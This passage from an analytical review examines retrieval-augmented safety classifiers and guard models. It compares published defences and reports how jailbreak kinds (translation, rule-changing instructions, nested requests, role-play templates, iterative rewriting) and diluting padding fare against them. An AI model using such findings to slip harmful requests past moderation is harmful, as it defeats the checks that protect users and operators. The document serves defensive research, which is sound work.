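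Retrieval made no real difference on MR, which also consists of film reviews. Instructor did better than random examples in 14 of the 18 combinations of task and input attack, BM25 in 13 and SBERT in 11. Retrieval helped more often than it hurt, but an operator could not assume that a given retriever would help with a new task.

### Newer models

Yu and colleagues repeated the attacks on four other models, using only RTE, and found that most still worked. Attacks developed on one model also transferred to others of similar size, with success rates of 15% to 40%, except for the attack that reworded the examples. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 was about 6 points less vulnerable to transferred attacks than the 13-billion version. These tests mainly measure how well the attacks transfer, not whether retrieval keeps its advantage.

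*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a later replication, but it tested only unaltered text. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B sorted political texts into categories, and the nearest examples beat random ones in all 12 comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16 in F1. On two of the three tasks, a simple vote among the labels of the same nearest examples achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's gain from retrieval. The language model improved on the vote mainly when those labels differed.

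If most of the benefit comes from the neighbours' labels, retrieval should help with a reworded text as long as its neighbours still have the right label. Yu and colleagues did not report how often this was the case.

Newer models can still follow wrong labels. When Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the examples, Llama-3.3-70B switched 66% to 91% of its predictions of those labels to match, depending on the task. Adding written definitions of the categories cut this to 9% on one task but only to about 80% on another. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that reversed labels never fully overrode the labels' usual meanings in small models. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that models with more capacity tolerated a larger share of flipped labels. The strong everyday meaning of "unsafe" may help a safety classifier resist swapped labels, whereas "assassination" and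 "terrorism", the labels swapped on the task with the 80% rate, can describe the same event.

Attacks on inputs may also have become less effective. *JevAdvBench* (2026) found that traditional edits to a single text, such as replacing words with synonyms, barely affected Jev, a recent decision-making model. If the model that reads the retrieved examples is already robust to such edits, retrieval can improve its robustness less.

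Irrelevant text had little effect on average in the 2024 study, and *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports the same for newer models. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9%, but many individual answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An attacker needs only one harmful text whose verdict changes to safe, so a stable average offers limited reassurance.

### Adding attacked examples to the store

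Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on attacked examples. Yu and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less compute, DARD (Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences), which puts the attacked examples in the retrieval store and leaves the model unchanged.

They applied the three input attacks to the training examples that the retriever had returned for the test inputs, and kept the 16,206 altered versions that fooled the model. They added these to the store and ran the usual search, allowing only one version of each example in a prompt. Without this limit, the retriever mostly returned several versions of the same example, which reduced accuracy and robustness.

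The table shows the results on RTE, the only task they used to test DARD, averaged over the three attacks on inputs.

| Method | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 18.5% |
| BM25 with DARD | 63.0% | 27.5% |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 8.5% |
| SBERT with DARD | 58.5% | 30.7% |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 12.8% |
| Instructor with DARD | 71.7% | 20.2% |
| Adversarial training, no retrieval | 60.5% | 30.5% |

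The reported 15% reduction in attack success comes from comparing DARD using SBERT to BM25 without DARD. With the same retriever, DARD reduced attack success by about 11 points for BM25 and Instructor and 30 points for SBERT. DARD with SBERT also had a lower attack success rate than adversarial training, but only because that rate is relative to accuracy on unaltered text. The two methods were about equally accurate under attack, and the adversarially trained model was more accurate on unaltered text (77% compared with 74%).

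DARD therefore roughly matched adversarial training without changing the model's weights. But neither was robust, since both fell to about 31% accuracy under attack on a true-or-false task, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

The test also favoured DARD because the store contained attacked versions of the examples closest to the test inputs, whereas an operator doesn't know in advance which inputs will arrive. The paper also reports inconsistent sizes for the RTE dataset, which raises further doubts. It gives 872 test items and 7,293 distinct training examples in one place, but only 277 test items and 2,489 training examples in another.

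### Would DARD stop a new kind of attack?

Yu and colleagues used the same three attacks to fill the store and to test it, so their results do not show whether DARD protects against other kinds of attack. A stored misspelling might help the retriever match a similar misspelling when one arrives, and it might help the reader learn that a garbled text can keep its original label. Neither effect would obviously help with a translation or a fictional frame. A more informative test would be to fill the store with misspellings and then attack with paraphrases.

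The evidence from other systems is mixed. Membrane, the safety memory that did so well against a character-level disguise, let through far more of the disguised requests when its library came from other attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training models to withstand word changes often gave little protection against inserted content. But *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that training a detector on simple paraphrases made it more robust to much stronger, unseen adaptive attacks. The last two studies changed a model's training, not its store of examples, so they show only that robustness sometimes transfers to new attacks.

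Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tried an idea similar to DARD on tabular data, replacing the examples in the model's context with attacked versions. On a set of loan applications, this raised the share of attacked cases that the model classified correctly from 9.9% to 41.2%. A conventional neural network classified 52.6% correctly with no defence and 81.5% after adversarial training. Attacked examples therefore helped the weaker model a lot, but switching to the conventional network would have helped more, even without a defence.

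### Explanations helped more than similarity

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested a different way to improve the examples, by attaching a short explanation of each label. Most of the tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The adversarial datasets contained sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail, such as assuming that two sentences agree because they share most of their words. These pairs were difficult new inputs, not reworded versions of ordinary ones.

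The table compares accuracy on an ordinary dataset with the average over seven adversarial ones, for two of the language models tested. The coverage method chooses a set of examples that together match as much of the input as possible.

| Examples in the prompt | Zephyr, ordinary | Zephyr, adversarial | GPT-3.5, ordinary | GPT-3.5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.1% | 57.2% | 71.9% | 61.4% |
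| Nearest by embedding | 77.0% | 55.6% | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Nearest by BM25 | 70.1% | 53.7% | 71.4% | 56.0% |
| Chosen for coverage | 79.9% | 59.7% | 77.4% | 59.5% |
| Plain, with explanations | 74.2% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |

Choosing the nearest examples by embedding improved accuracy on ordinary text but reduced it on the adversarial datasets. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that retrieval helped slightly under attack, but the difference is probably due to the kind of test. A reworded review still resembles other reviews with the same label, so similar examples remain useful. In the adversarial datasets, similarity is often a poor guide to the label, so the nearest examples are more likely to mislead. A safety classifier faces the same problem when a harmless remark shares most of its words with a racist one.

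The quality of the explanations mattered. GPT-3.5 wrote the most effective ones after being given a few human-written explanations. These raised average accuracy across all the datasets by 3 to 7 points for each of the five models tested. Human-written explanations helped only two of the five, possibly because models given them tended to write explanations that merely repeated the new input. When He and colleagues attached explanations to the wrong examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations.

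They did not test retrieved examples with explanations, the combination Class-RAG uses, because they considered writing explanations for the whole training set too expensive.

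## What happens when the retrieved text misleads the classifier?

A retrieval-augmented classifier can give the wrong verdict even when each of its parts works as intended. In Guo and colleagues' example from the first section, the harmless remark "I don't like the black color" retrieves a similarly worded racist sentence, which is correctly labeled unsafe in the library. Given that sentence as context, the classifier may flag the remark too.

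The retrieved example is labeled correctly and is misleading only for this input, so an operator can't fix the problem by changing the label. The operator could add the harmless remark to the library as a safe example, but that would help only with the same remark and others very close to it.

*CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) reports similar failures in Chinese content moderation. One harmless comment objected that someone had needlessly mentioned a roommate's home region. The search returned disparaging remarks about people from another region, which may lead a classifier to flag the objection too. Poor matches can also lead a classifier to miss harmful content. For a comment that tied Africa to poverty and disease, which the dataset labels as biased, the search returned a loosely related sentence with no comparable stereotype, and the classifier misclassified the comment.

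### How often do the nearest examples have the wrong label?

Guo and colleagues compared inputs from five datasets with library examples that had a similarity of at least 0.85 to the input. The table shows how often the input and the example had the same label. The ToxiGen row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Dataset | Labels agree | Harmless input, unsafe example | Harmful input, safe example |
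|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| WildMix | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| ToxiGen | 81% | 15% | 5% |
| Prosocial | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Dynahate | 29% | 35% | 36% |

Copying the retrieved example's label would be correct 99% of the time on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, but only 29% of the time on Dynahate, a set of hate speech and harmless look-alikes.

Guo and colleagues attribute the Dynahate figure to labelling errors and an imbalance between the labels, but neither seems sufficient. The inputs and the examples were both split almost evenly between safe and unsafe, so random labels would agree about half the time. Labelling errors could pull agreement down towards 50%, but not to 29%. A more likely cause is that Dynahate contains many nearly identical texts with opposite labels.

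Data from Bluesky suggest that such look-alikes are also common in ordinary posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* examined the 1,000 unmoderated posts that most resembled a sample of moderated ones. Human annotators judged 34.6% of them unsafe, compared with 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. Posts that resembled moderated ones were therefore much more likely to be unsafe, but about two-thirds were harmless. The unsafe share would be higher among all look-alikes, because the 1,000 posts excluded those Bluesky had already moderated.

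A stricter similarity threshold removes some bad matches, and a separate threshold for each stored post, as in the voting system of Lu and colleagues, may do the same. But any threshold strict enough to exclude a near-copy with the opposite meaning also excludes less similar examples that would have helped. Guo and colleagues concluded that adjusting the threshold was not enough and that they had to change how the reader model uses the retrieved text.

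### What retrieval added and what training added

To test the parts of their system, ADRAG, separately, Guo and colleagues trained the same language model, ModernBERT with 395 million parameters, in three ways on a single dataset of chatbot prompts, WildJailbreak. The first version used no retrieval. The second used plain retrieval, receiving library examples alongside each input. The third also trained on retrieved examples that the researchers had deliberately perturbed.

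The table gives F1 scores and the share of inputs for which each retrieval version apparently received at least one example. The average gives larger datasets more weight.

| Dataset | F1, no retrieval | F1, plain retrieval | F1, disturbed training | Inputs with examples, plain | Inputs with examples, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.5% | 98.9% |
| WildMix | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 13.8% | 97.0% |
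| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.689 | 14.4% | 78.6% |
| ToxiGen | 0.395 | 0.407 | 0.451 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| Prosocial | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 19.8% | 99.6% |
| Dynahate | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.516 | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| Average | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.600 | | |

Plain retrieval raised the average by only 0.006. Disturbed training added another 0.037, about 86% of the total gain. With every dataset weighted equally, plain retrieval lowered the average from 0.656 to 0.653.

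Plain retrieval lowered F1 the most on Dynahate, from 0.528 to 0.471. On that dataset, 71% of the retrieved examples had the wrong label for the input. Disturbed training recovered most of the loss, but the model still did slightly worse on Dynahate than the version without retrieval.

Misleading examples can't explain every change in the table. On ToxicChat, plain retrieval lowered F1 by 0.016, although only one input in seven came with examples and nearly all of those had the right label. Differences of this size may be variation between training runs. If so, the average gain of 0.006 from plain retrieval is too small to show that it helps.

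The gain from disturbed training is larger, but that comparison also changes the similarity threshold. The plain version used only examples with a similarity of at least 0.85, while the version with disturbed training accepted anything above 0.6 and so saw far more examples, as the last two columns show. Guo and colleagues explain that plain retrieval needed the stricter threshold to filter out noise, so disturbed training may have made the looser threshold usable. They do not report results for plain retrieval at 0.6 or disturbed training at 0.85, which would show how much each change contributed.

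The two retrieval versions also had information that the third lacked. All three were trained only on WildJailbreak, but the retrieval library evidently held labelled examples from the other datasets too, since most Dynahate inputs had a very close match in it. Plain retrieval gained strikingly little from these examples.

### Training on disturbed retrievals

Training begins with ordinary retrieval. For each training input, the retriever fetches the most similar library examples that pass the threshold, and the model learns to predict the correct label from the input and those examples together. Guo and colleagues then prepare further sets of examples for the same input, using four kinds of disturbance:

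- **Altered library entries.** A separate language model rewrites retrieved examples so that they become ambiguous or contradict their original label. This imitates a library with errors in it.
- **A different search.** Another embedding model or another measure of similarity, such as word matching, chooses the examples. This prepares the reader for changes to the retriever.
- **A looser threshold.** The search also returns examples that are only loosely related to the input.
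- **Noise in the text.** Small changes to characters and word order affect both the input and the examples, as they would if users typed carelessly.

The model has to give the correct label with the clean examples and with the disturbed ones. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = L_clean + λ · L_disturbed

Each term is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The weight λ sets how much the perturbed examples count.

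Suppose a model that follows its examples closely gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with clean examples and 0.3 with disturbed ones, for losses of 0.11 and 1.20. A more cautious model that gives 0.7 in both cases has a loss of 0.36 each time. Training on the clean loss alone would favour the first model. If the disturbed loss is added with a weight of λ = 1, the totals are 1.31 and 0.71, so training favours the cautious model. It does so for any λ above about 0.3.

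A model can lower this loss by learning which examples to rely on, or by relying less on all of them. Both approaches would produce similar results on Dynahate, but the second would also lose some of the benefit of good examples. The average gain suggests that the ADRAG model still used good examples, though the experiment does not measure this directly.

The method is also described as adversarial training, but it is milder than the textbook version, which looks for the worst disturbance at every training step. Guo and colleagues instead prepared all the disturbed sets before training the classifier. They used reinforcement learning to make the rewriting model better at fooling the classifier, which raised its success rate by about 6%, but the disturbances no longer adapted to the classifier's remaining weaknesses once training began.

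### A smaller reader and a check on new labels

Large readers are slow, so Guo and colleagues used distillation, training a small model (the student, with 149 million parameters) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). If the teacher gives an input a 0.8 probability of being unsafe, the student learns to output 0.8, which carries more information than the label "unsafe".

At first only the teacher trains, so that the student doesn't copy its early mistakes. Then both train together. Finally, the teacher stays fixed while the student continues to learn from it.

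Distilling the small model from a teacher worked better than training it directly on disturbed retrievals. The directly trained model averaged an F1 of 0.792 on ten benchmarks, even after the researchers tried 600 combinations of training settings. The distilled student reached 0.821 after 100 trials, close to the teacher's 0.831. Small models seem to have particular difficulty learning to use retrieved examples, and a teacher can help them learn much of what they fail to learn alone.

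ADRAG also has a rule for adding new examples to the library. People and grader models label each candidate, and the system accepts it only if

all n labels agree, and n ≥ k

where k is a minimum number of labels. Suppose k is 3 and each of three labellers independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. All three are right 72.9% of the time and all wrong 0.1% of the time. The rule would accept about 73% of candidates, and only about one in 730 of those would have the wrong label.

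Labellers' mistakes are rarely independent, since people and models often misjudge the same difficult texts. The rule also tends to reject borderline cases, because labellers disagree about them, but those are the cases where a reader most needs examples. Nor does it prevent the problem in the opening example. Every labeller would agree that the racist sentence is unsafe, so it would enter the library and keep turning up beside harmless remarks about the colour black.

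### Benchmark scores and speed

In their main comparison, Guo and colleagues trained ADRAG on WildMix and Dynahate together and tested it on those two datasets and eight others. The table shows F1 for selected datasets, the simple average F1 over the eight others, and the time within which the model processed 99% of inputs. The model without retrieval is the same ModernBERT, trained in the ordinary way.

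| | No retrieval (395M) | ADRAG (395M) | ADRAG (149M) | WildGuard (7B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildMix | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.905 | 0.819 |
| Dynahate | 0.861 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.630 | 0.752 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.964 | 0.641 |
| ToxicChat | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.925 |
| Prosocial | 0.671 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.763 | 0.608 |
| CounterfactualFair | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.871 | 0.907 | 0.935 |
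| JailJudge | 0.601 | 0.650 | 0.636 | 0.531 | 0.436 |
| Average of eight other datasets | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.775 |
| Time for 99% of inputs | 4.4 ms | 4.4 ms | 3.1 ms | 50.6 ms | 50.7 ms |

The small ADRAG model achieved 98.5% of WildGuard's average score with about one-fiftieth of the parameters. Its average was that close mainly because of a large lead on JailJudge. WildGuard scored higher on seven of the eight other datasets, with a substantial lead on WildJailbreak, which contains many deliberately disguised requests.

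The comparison with GPT-4 also depends on JailJudge. GPT-4 averaged 0.806 on the eight datasets but scored only 0.211 on JailJudge. Without that dataset, GPT-4 averages 0.890 and the small ADRAG model 0.880. GPT-4's JailJudge score rose to 0.595 when the researchers sent it the prompts directly and counted a refusal as a verdict of unsafe.

ADRAG raised the 395-million-parameter model's average score by 0.02 compared with ordinary training. It raised F1 on Dynahate by 0.028, whereas it had lowered it in the earlier experiment. The obvious difference is that this time the model had trained on Dynahate and could learn how often close matches there have the wrong label. An operator whose inputs change over time can't count on that advantage.

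Guo and colleagues chose the settings of the model without retrieval by its average score on the same ten benchmarks, and may have done the same for ADRAG. This gave the small models some advantage over WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which were not tuned this way.

ADRAG is fast because its reader is small; the lookup only adds time. At 300 queries per second, the small model took about 5 milliseconds in total, including just under 2 for the search, or roughly a tenth of WildGuard's time. The accuracy and speed figures may not describe exactly the same system, however. For at least part of the retrieval analysis, the researchers used an embedding model with 1.5 billion parameters, ten times the size of the small reader, but they used a different embedding model for the speed test.

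### Retrieval in other moderation systems

Results from other systems vary about as much as ADRAG's do between datasets. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of adapting a seven-billion-parameter model to Chinese moderation. The untrained model had an average F1 of 64.3 out of 100. Their version of Class-RAG reached 75.5, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.2 and beat Class-RAG in all six categories. On harmless texts, Class-RAG scored 56.0 and fine-tuning 63.7, which fits Wu and colleagues' account of hostile examples causing false alarms.

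CARO, Wu and colleagues' own method, uses retrieval only to prepare training data. A large model writes out comparisons between each training text and similar labelled cases, and a smaller model learns to reason in the same way. In use, the smaller model generates its own comparison cases instead of searching a library. CARO scored 89.2, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still be misled by a comparison it invents. They implemented the competing methods in this test themselves, so Class-RAG may be able to score higher than 75.5.

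Results from a working moderation service are more favourable to retrieval. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, gave a language model past cases and expert rules while it sorted inputs by type of risk, using a three-level scheme with 94 categories at the finest level. Ten retrieved items raised accuracy from 46.7% to 82.1%. Randomly chosen items raised it to only 57.0%, so most of the gain came from finding relevant ones.

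False positives rose only from 6.4% to 7.1% of 566 harmless inputs, about four more messages, so misleading material is not always a serious problem. But retrieving more items did not always help, and accuracy fell to 79.2% with thirty. Lower-ranked items are less similar to the input, so they are more likely to mislead the classifier. Sun and Zhang used ordinary examples from the service, so their results don't show what would happen if an attacker reworded an input to retrieve misleading examples.

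### Harmless passages can change a verdict too

Retrieved text can cause errors even when it isn't mislabeled. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave chatbots Wikipedia passages along with harmful questions. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and about four-fifths of those unsafe answers followed passages that contained nothing harmful.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether guard models have a similar weakness. They used three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful queries alone and then again with five Wikipedia passages placed before the query. Since the passages did not change what the user was asking for, the verdict should have stayed the same. Their measure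 is the flip rate:

flip rate = texts whose verdict changes / all texts

Suppose a guard flags 80 of 100 harmful queries. With the passages added, it stops flagging eight of those and starts flagging three it had missed. The flip rate is 11%, and recall falls from 80% to 75%. The flip rate alone doesn't show whether a guard got better or worse, so She and colleagues also counted how many flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

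On average, 10.9% of verdicts on queries flipped, and 72% of the flips were for the worse. The flip rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about 90% of its flips were for the worse. Across the five guards, the average share of harmful queries missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

When the guards judged chatbots' replies instead of queries, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. These replies had no reliable labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. A guard's stability in one role did not predict its stability in the other. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on queries but the least stable on replies, where about 15% of its verdicts flipped.

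A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. On replies, for instance, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. But for some guards, additional passages changed the share of flips that were for the worse. For Llama Guard 4 on queries, that share was 55% with one passage and 95% with ten. Part of the first passage's effect may come from the instruction to answer from the documents, which the researchers added along with it. They give no results for the instruction alone.

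Passages from a different retriever still flipped some verdicts, though fewer. Even random passages flipped many, so a bad match is not the only cause.

Judging by the direction of the errors, harmless encyclopedia text seems to bias verdicts towards "safe". She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that tend to trigger false alarms. About 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of the flips were for the worse, and the false positive rate fell overall.

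### Why would irrelevant text hide a harmful request?

One possible explanation is dilution. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful texts inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guards, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. The guards caught 76% of harmful texts when the total length was about 250 words, but only 25% at about 32,000 words. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia text with copies of the harmful text, detection fell only from 85% to 68% over the same lengths, so the drop in the first test came mainly from the shrinking share of harmful text.

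Dilution may also explain why one passage had such a large effect in the study by She and colleagues. Their passages had at least 1,000 characters each, or roughly 160 words. A 15-word query makes up about 9% of the text with one such passage and about 2% with five, so most of the dilution comes from the first passage.

The two studies differ on whether related text is worse than random text. In the study by She and colleagues, most guards changed fewer verdicts on replies when the passages were random. Chen, Wu and Hu found that guards caught slightly more harm when the surrounding text was on a related topic, perhaps because the topic kept signs of risk in view. The measures are not equivalent, since the flip rate used by She and colleagues counts changes in both directions.

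Neither study tested a retrieval-augmented safety classifier. The passages were reference documents without labels, and the guard models weren't trained to use them. Labelled examples are often shorter, and a reader like ADRAG's learns during training which part of the text to judge. Both differences might make a retrieval-augmented classifier more stable. But a wrong label points directly to a wrong verdict, which an encyclopedia passage does not. When Meta's researchers swapped all the labels in Class-RAG's library, the classifier flagged nearly every harmless prompt. The flip rates are good evidence that guard models react to irrelevant text, but they don't measure how often labelled examples would mislead a trained reader.

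### Simple remedies

She et al. told the guards to ignore the passages and judge only the query or the reply. This slightly lowered the flip rate for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on replies. On queries, however, it also increased the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five guards.

They also let GPT-oss-120B reason for longer before giving a verdict. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on replies. The smaller GPT-oss-20B often reached its output limit while still reasoning, and gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases.

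Chen, Wu and Hu had more success by splitting long text into pieces and flagging the whole text if the guard flagged any piece. A version that adjusted the size of the pieces to the length of the text raised the average F1 of six guards from 0.65 to 0.82. It also raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, since every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm.

A retrieval-augmented classifier could apply the same idea by judging each input twice, once with examples and once without, and flagging it if either verdict is unsafe. Misleading safe examples could then no longer hide a harmful request that the reader would recognise without them. But the classifier could no longer use examples to clear harmless text that looks bad out of context. In the music app, the search for "I Deserve to Bleed" would stay blocked even after the library had correctly identified it as a song title.

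## Can a library that learns from missed attacks keep up with new ones?

Training a classifier to cope with misleading examples does little against an attack that resembles nothing in the library. An operator can add an example of a new attack only after noticing it, and several research groups have tried to shorten that delay by having the system collect its own examples.

Suppose someone hides a harmful request inside a long fictional scene of a kind the library doesn't contain. The update loop then has four steps:

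1. The classifier misses the attack, and the chatbot answers.
2. A later check catches it. This might be a second model that reads the reply, or a human reviewer.
3. The system stores the attack in the library, labelled disallowed.
4. Someone tries a similar attack, the retriever finds the stored one, and the classifier flags the new input.

The loop never prevents the first success. How many more follow depends partly on the later check. If it catches a share q of the missed attacks, and each catch is independent of the others, the average number that pass unnoticed before the first catch is

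(1 − q) / q

On average, the check misses one attack before its first catch if it catches half of them, and nine if it catches a tenth. After the first catch, the library's protection depends on how many variants of the attack a stored example can match.

### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should concentrate on noticing new attacks and quickly blocking similar ones, because no defence had stopped every attack. They tested this with six kinds of attack on three chatbots, each screened by the guard model Llama Guard 2. They gave the defender only a few successful examples of each kind, then measured how often further attacks succeeded, using both the same methods and variants the defender had not seen, such as requests disguised in a different code.

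One example gives a guard little to learn from, so the researchers had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each kind of attack, aimed at other harmful goals. Fine-tuning the guard on these imitations and one real example of each kind cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack and more than 15 for unseen variants. If half of all attacks had succeeded before, about 0.2% of the same kinds and 3% of the unseen variants would succeed afterwards.

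Adding the imitations to fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate across both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. DARD, the defence that stores attacked versions of ordinary examples, also multiplies its examples in advance, but by applying known attacks to them.

Peng and colleagues also tried retrieval, showing the guard the five stored attacks or imitations most similar to each input. This worked less well than fine-tuning, but it lost less of its effect on unseen variants than a method that matched text patterns. The comparison put retrieval at some disadvantage because Llama Guard 2 had not been trained to use retrieved examples, the examples were all attacks, and the search used a small embedding model.

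Learning from missed attacks can work when an attacker needs many exchanges to do much damage, because the operator has time to respond. It is inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm, because the system has to see a successful attack before it can block the next one. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the operator could recognise successful attacks afterwards, which is difficult.

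### Finding the right examples is not enough

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues at Peking University (2025) used retrieval to build a defense that learns from missed attacks. They stored 50,000 harmful requests, each with a suitable refusal. For each new question, the system retrieves the most similar requests and adds them, with their refusals, to the chatbot's prompt. The chatbot then decides whether to answer. Although there is no separate safety classifier, the defense depends on the retriever in the same way.

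The researchers chose three published attacks to stand in for new ones and added 100 examples of each to the library. The table shows the attack success rate averaged across three chatbots. The fixed examples were the same for every question.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Instructions that try to change the chatbot's rules | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
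| Request nested inside another task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval worked very well. For the last two attacks in the table, 8 to 16 stored examples were enough for nearly all the retrieved examples to be of the right kind, even with 50,000 other entries in the library. Yet one in five attacks that tried to change the chatbot's rules still succeeded, and against Qwen, one of the chatbots, one in three did. The chatbot evidently received examples of refusals to the same kind of attack and sometimes answered anyway. A guard model that only has to give a verdict might make better use of these examples, but the study did not test one.

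Attacks that a language model refines over many attempts were also hard to block. One such method succeeded 33.3% of the time without a defence, 21.5% with fixed examples and 15.9% with retrieval. The researchers had added no examples of this attack, so the result shows only how much the general library helped.

The evidence on harmless use is weaker. Every stored example ended in a refusal, so the main risk is that the chatbot would start refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words. Average scores on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, but these tests would not reveal the problem because few of their questions resemble a harmful request.

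### How GuardrailAgent learns

Chang and colleagues built the complete loop into GuardrailAgent, which has three stores: about 2,400 attack prompts, summaries of the attack strategies in 30 research papers, and about 900 harmful replies.

The system first searches its stored attacks for any that resemble the incoming prompt. If the search doesn't flag the prompt, a language model compares it with the strategy summaries. A prompt that passes both checks reaches the chatbot, and the system then compares the chatbot's reply with the stored harmful replies. When this output check catches an attack that the input checks missed, the system adds the prompt to its stored attacks.

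GuardrailAgent also learns from published material. It searches for public collections of attack prompts, using downloads and likes as a guide to quality, and summarises new papers about attacks. Its set of strategy summaries grows only from this published material. The system can store attacks it has missed, but it can't derive a new strategy from them.

In the main test, which used the chatbot ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of attacks overall and Llama Guard 4 caught 72.0%. GuardrailAgent's input checks alone caught 93.1%, so the output check added less than one percentage point. Results were similar with two other chatbots. Overall detection fell to 87.8% when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the language model behind GuardrailAgent.

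The overall figure averages results over nine attack methods with 160 prompts each. The table groups the methods by type and includes a separate test on jailbreak prompts from real conversations.

| Type of attack | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role-play templates (two methods) | 100%, 100% | 49%, 65% |
| Encoded text (two methods) | 98%, 99% | 100%, 97% |
| Automatically varied prompts (two methods) | 100%, 100% | 72%, 86% |
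| Optimised string added to the request | 94% | 62% |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model (two methods) | 76%, 78% | 67%, 51% |
| Prompts from real conversations | 88% | 54% |

GuardrailAgent's lead is largest on role-play templates, which suit a similarity search because they repeat long stretches of text. Both systems' averages would have been lower if they had included more methods that repeatedly rewrite the prompt.

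### Was it a fair comparison?

GuardrailAgent's two stores contained material closely related to much of the test. Its stored prompts included attacks made with two of the nine test methods, as well as the public collection associated with the two role-play templates. Its strategy summaries covered papers on at least four of the methods. The test therefore mostly measures how well the system recognises new examples of documented attacks. This is useful because many attackers reuse published methods, but it does not show how well the system handles unknown ones. GuardrailAgent also missed 24% of the attacks made with one of the rewriting methods, even though that method appeared in both stores.

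GuardrailAgent was also stricter, wrongly flagging 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. Llama Guard 4 would probably have caught more attacks than it did if its threshold had been set to produce as many false alarms as GuardrailAgent, but Chang and colleagues did not test this. The comparison with OpenAI's Moderation service is clearer, because that service flagged more harmless prompts (2.2%) and caught only 39.6% of attacks.

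The harmless prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them, and the published samples include an email asking for more time on homework and an explanation of renewable energy. Some were role-plays, but none of the samples resembles the alarming-sounding questions that cause many false positives in other guards.

Two of the false alarms reveal a problem with collecting prompts automatically. A request for a beginner's coding exercise matched a stored prompt asking a chatbot to act as a coding mentor, and a request for a day's itinerary in Rome matched one for planning a trip. Both stored prompts came from a public collection of jailbreaks, but the published extracts look harmless. Chang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to cautious matching. A simpler explanation is that the collection contained ordinary prompts and GuardrailAgent stored them as attacks.

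GuardrailAgent is also slow. Its input checks took 6.8 seconds on average and its output check another 3.6, mostly because of calls to an outside language model. The small ADRAG model needed about 5 milliseconds, including its search. Most traffic is harmless and goes through every GuardrailAgent check, which costs about $9,000 per million queries.

### From an empty library

To isolate the feedback loop, Chang and colleagues emptied GuardrailAgent's stores of attacks and strategies and cut off outside material. At first, the input checks caught 3.3% of attacks. After about 90 attacks, they caught 80.0%, averaged over three runs.

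Most of this progress probably came from repetitive attacks. When the researchers gave the system one attack method at a time, it needed only a few stored examples to catch almost every attack based on a role-play template. It learned the two methods that repeatedly rewrite a prompt much less well, because each rewritten prompt differs more from the last. If the combined test used the nine methods equally, as the main test did, a system that caught every attack from the other seven methods and none from the rewriting methods would score 78%. The 80% figure therefore doesn't imply that GuardrailAgent had learned to recognise most kinds of attack equally well.

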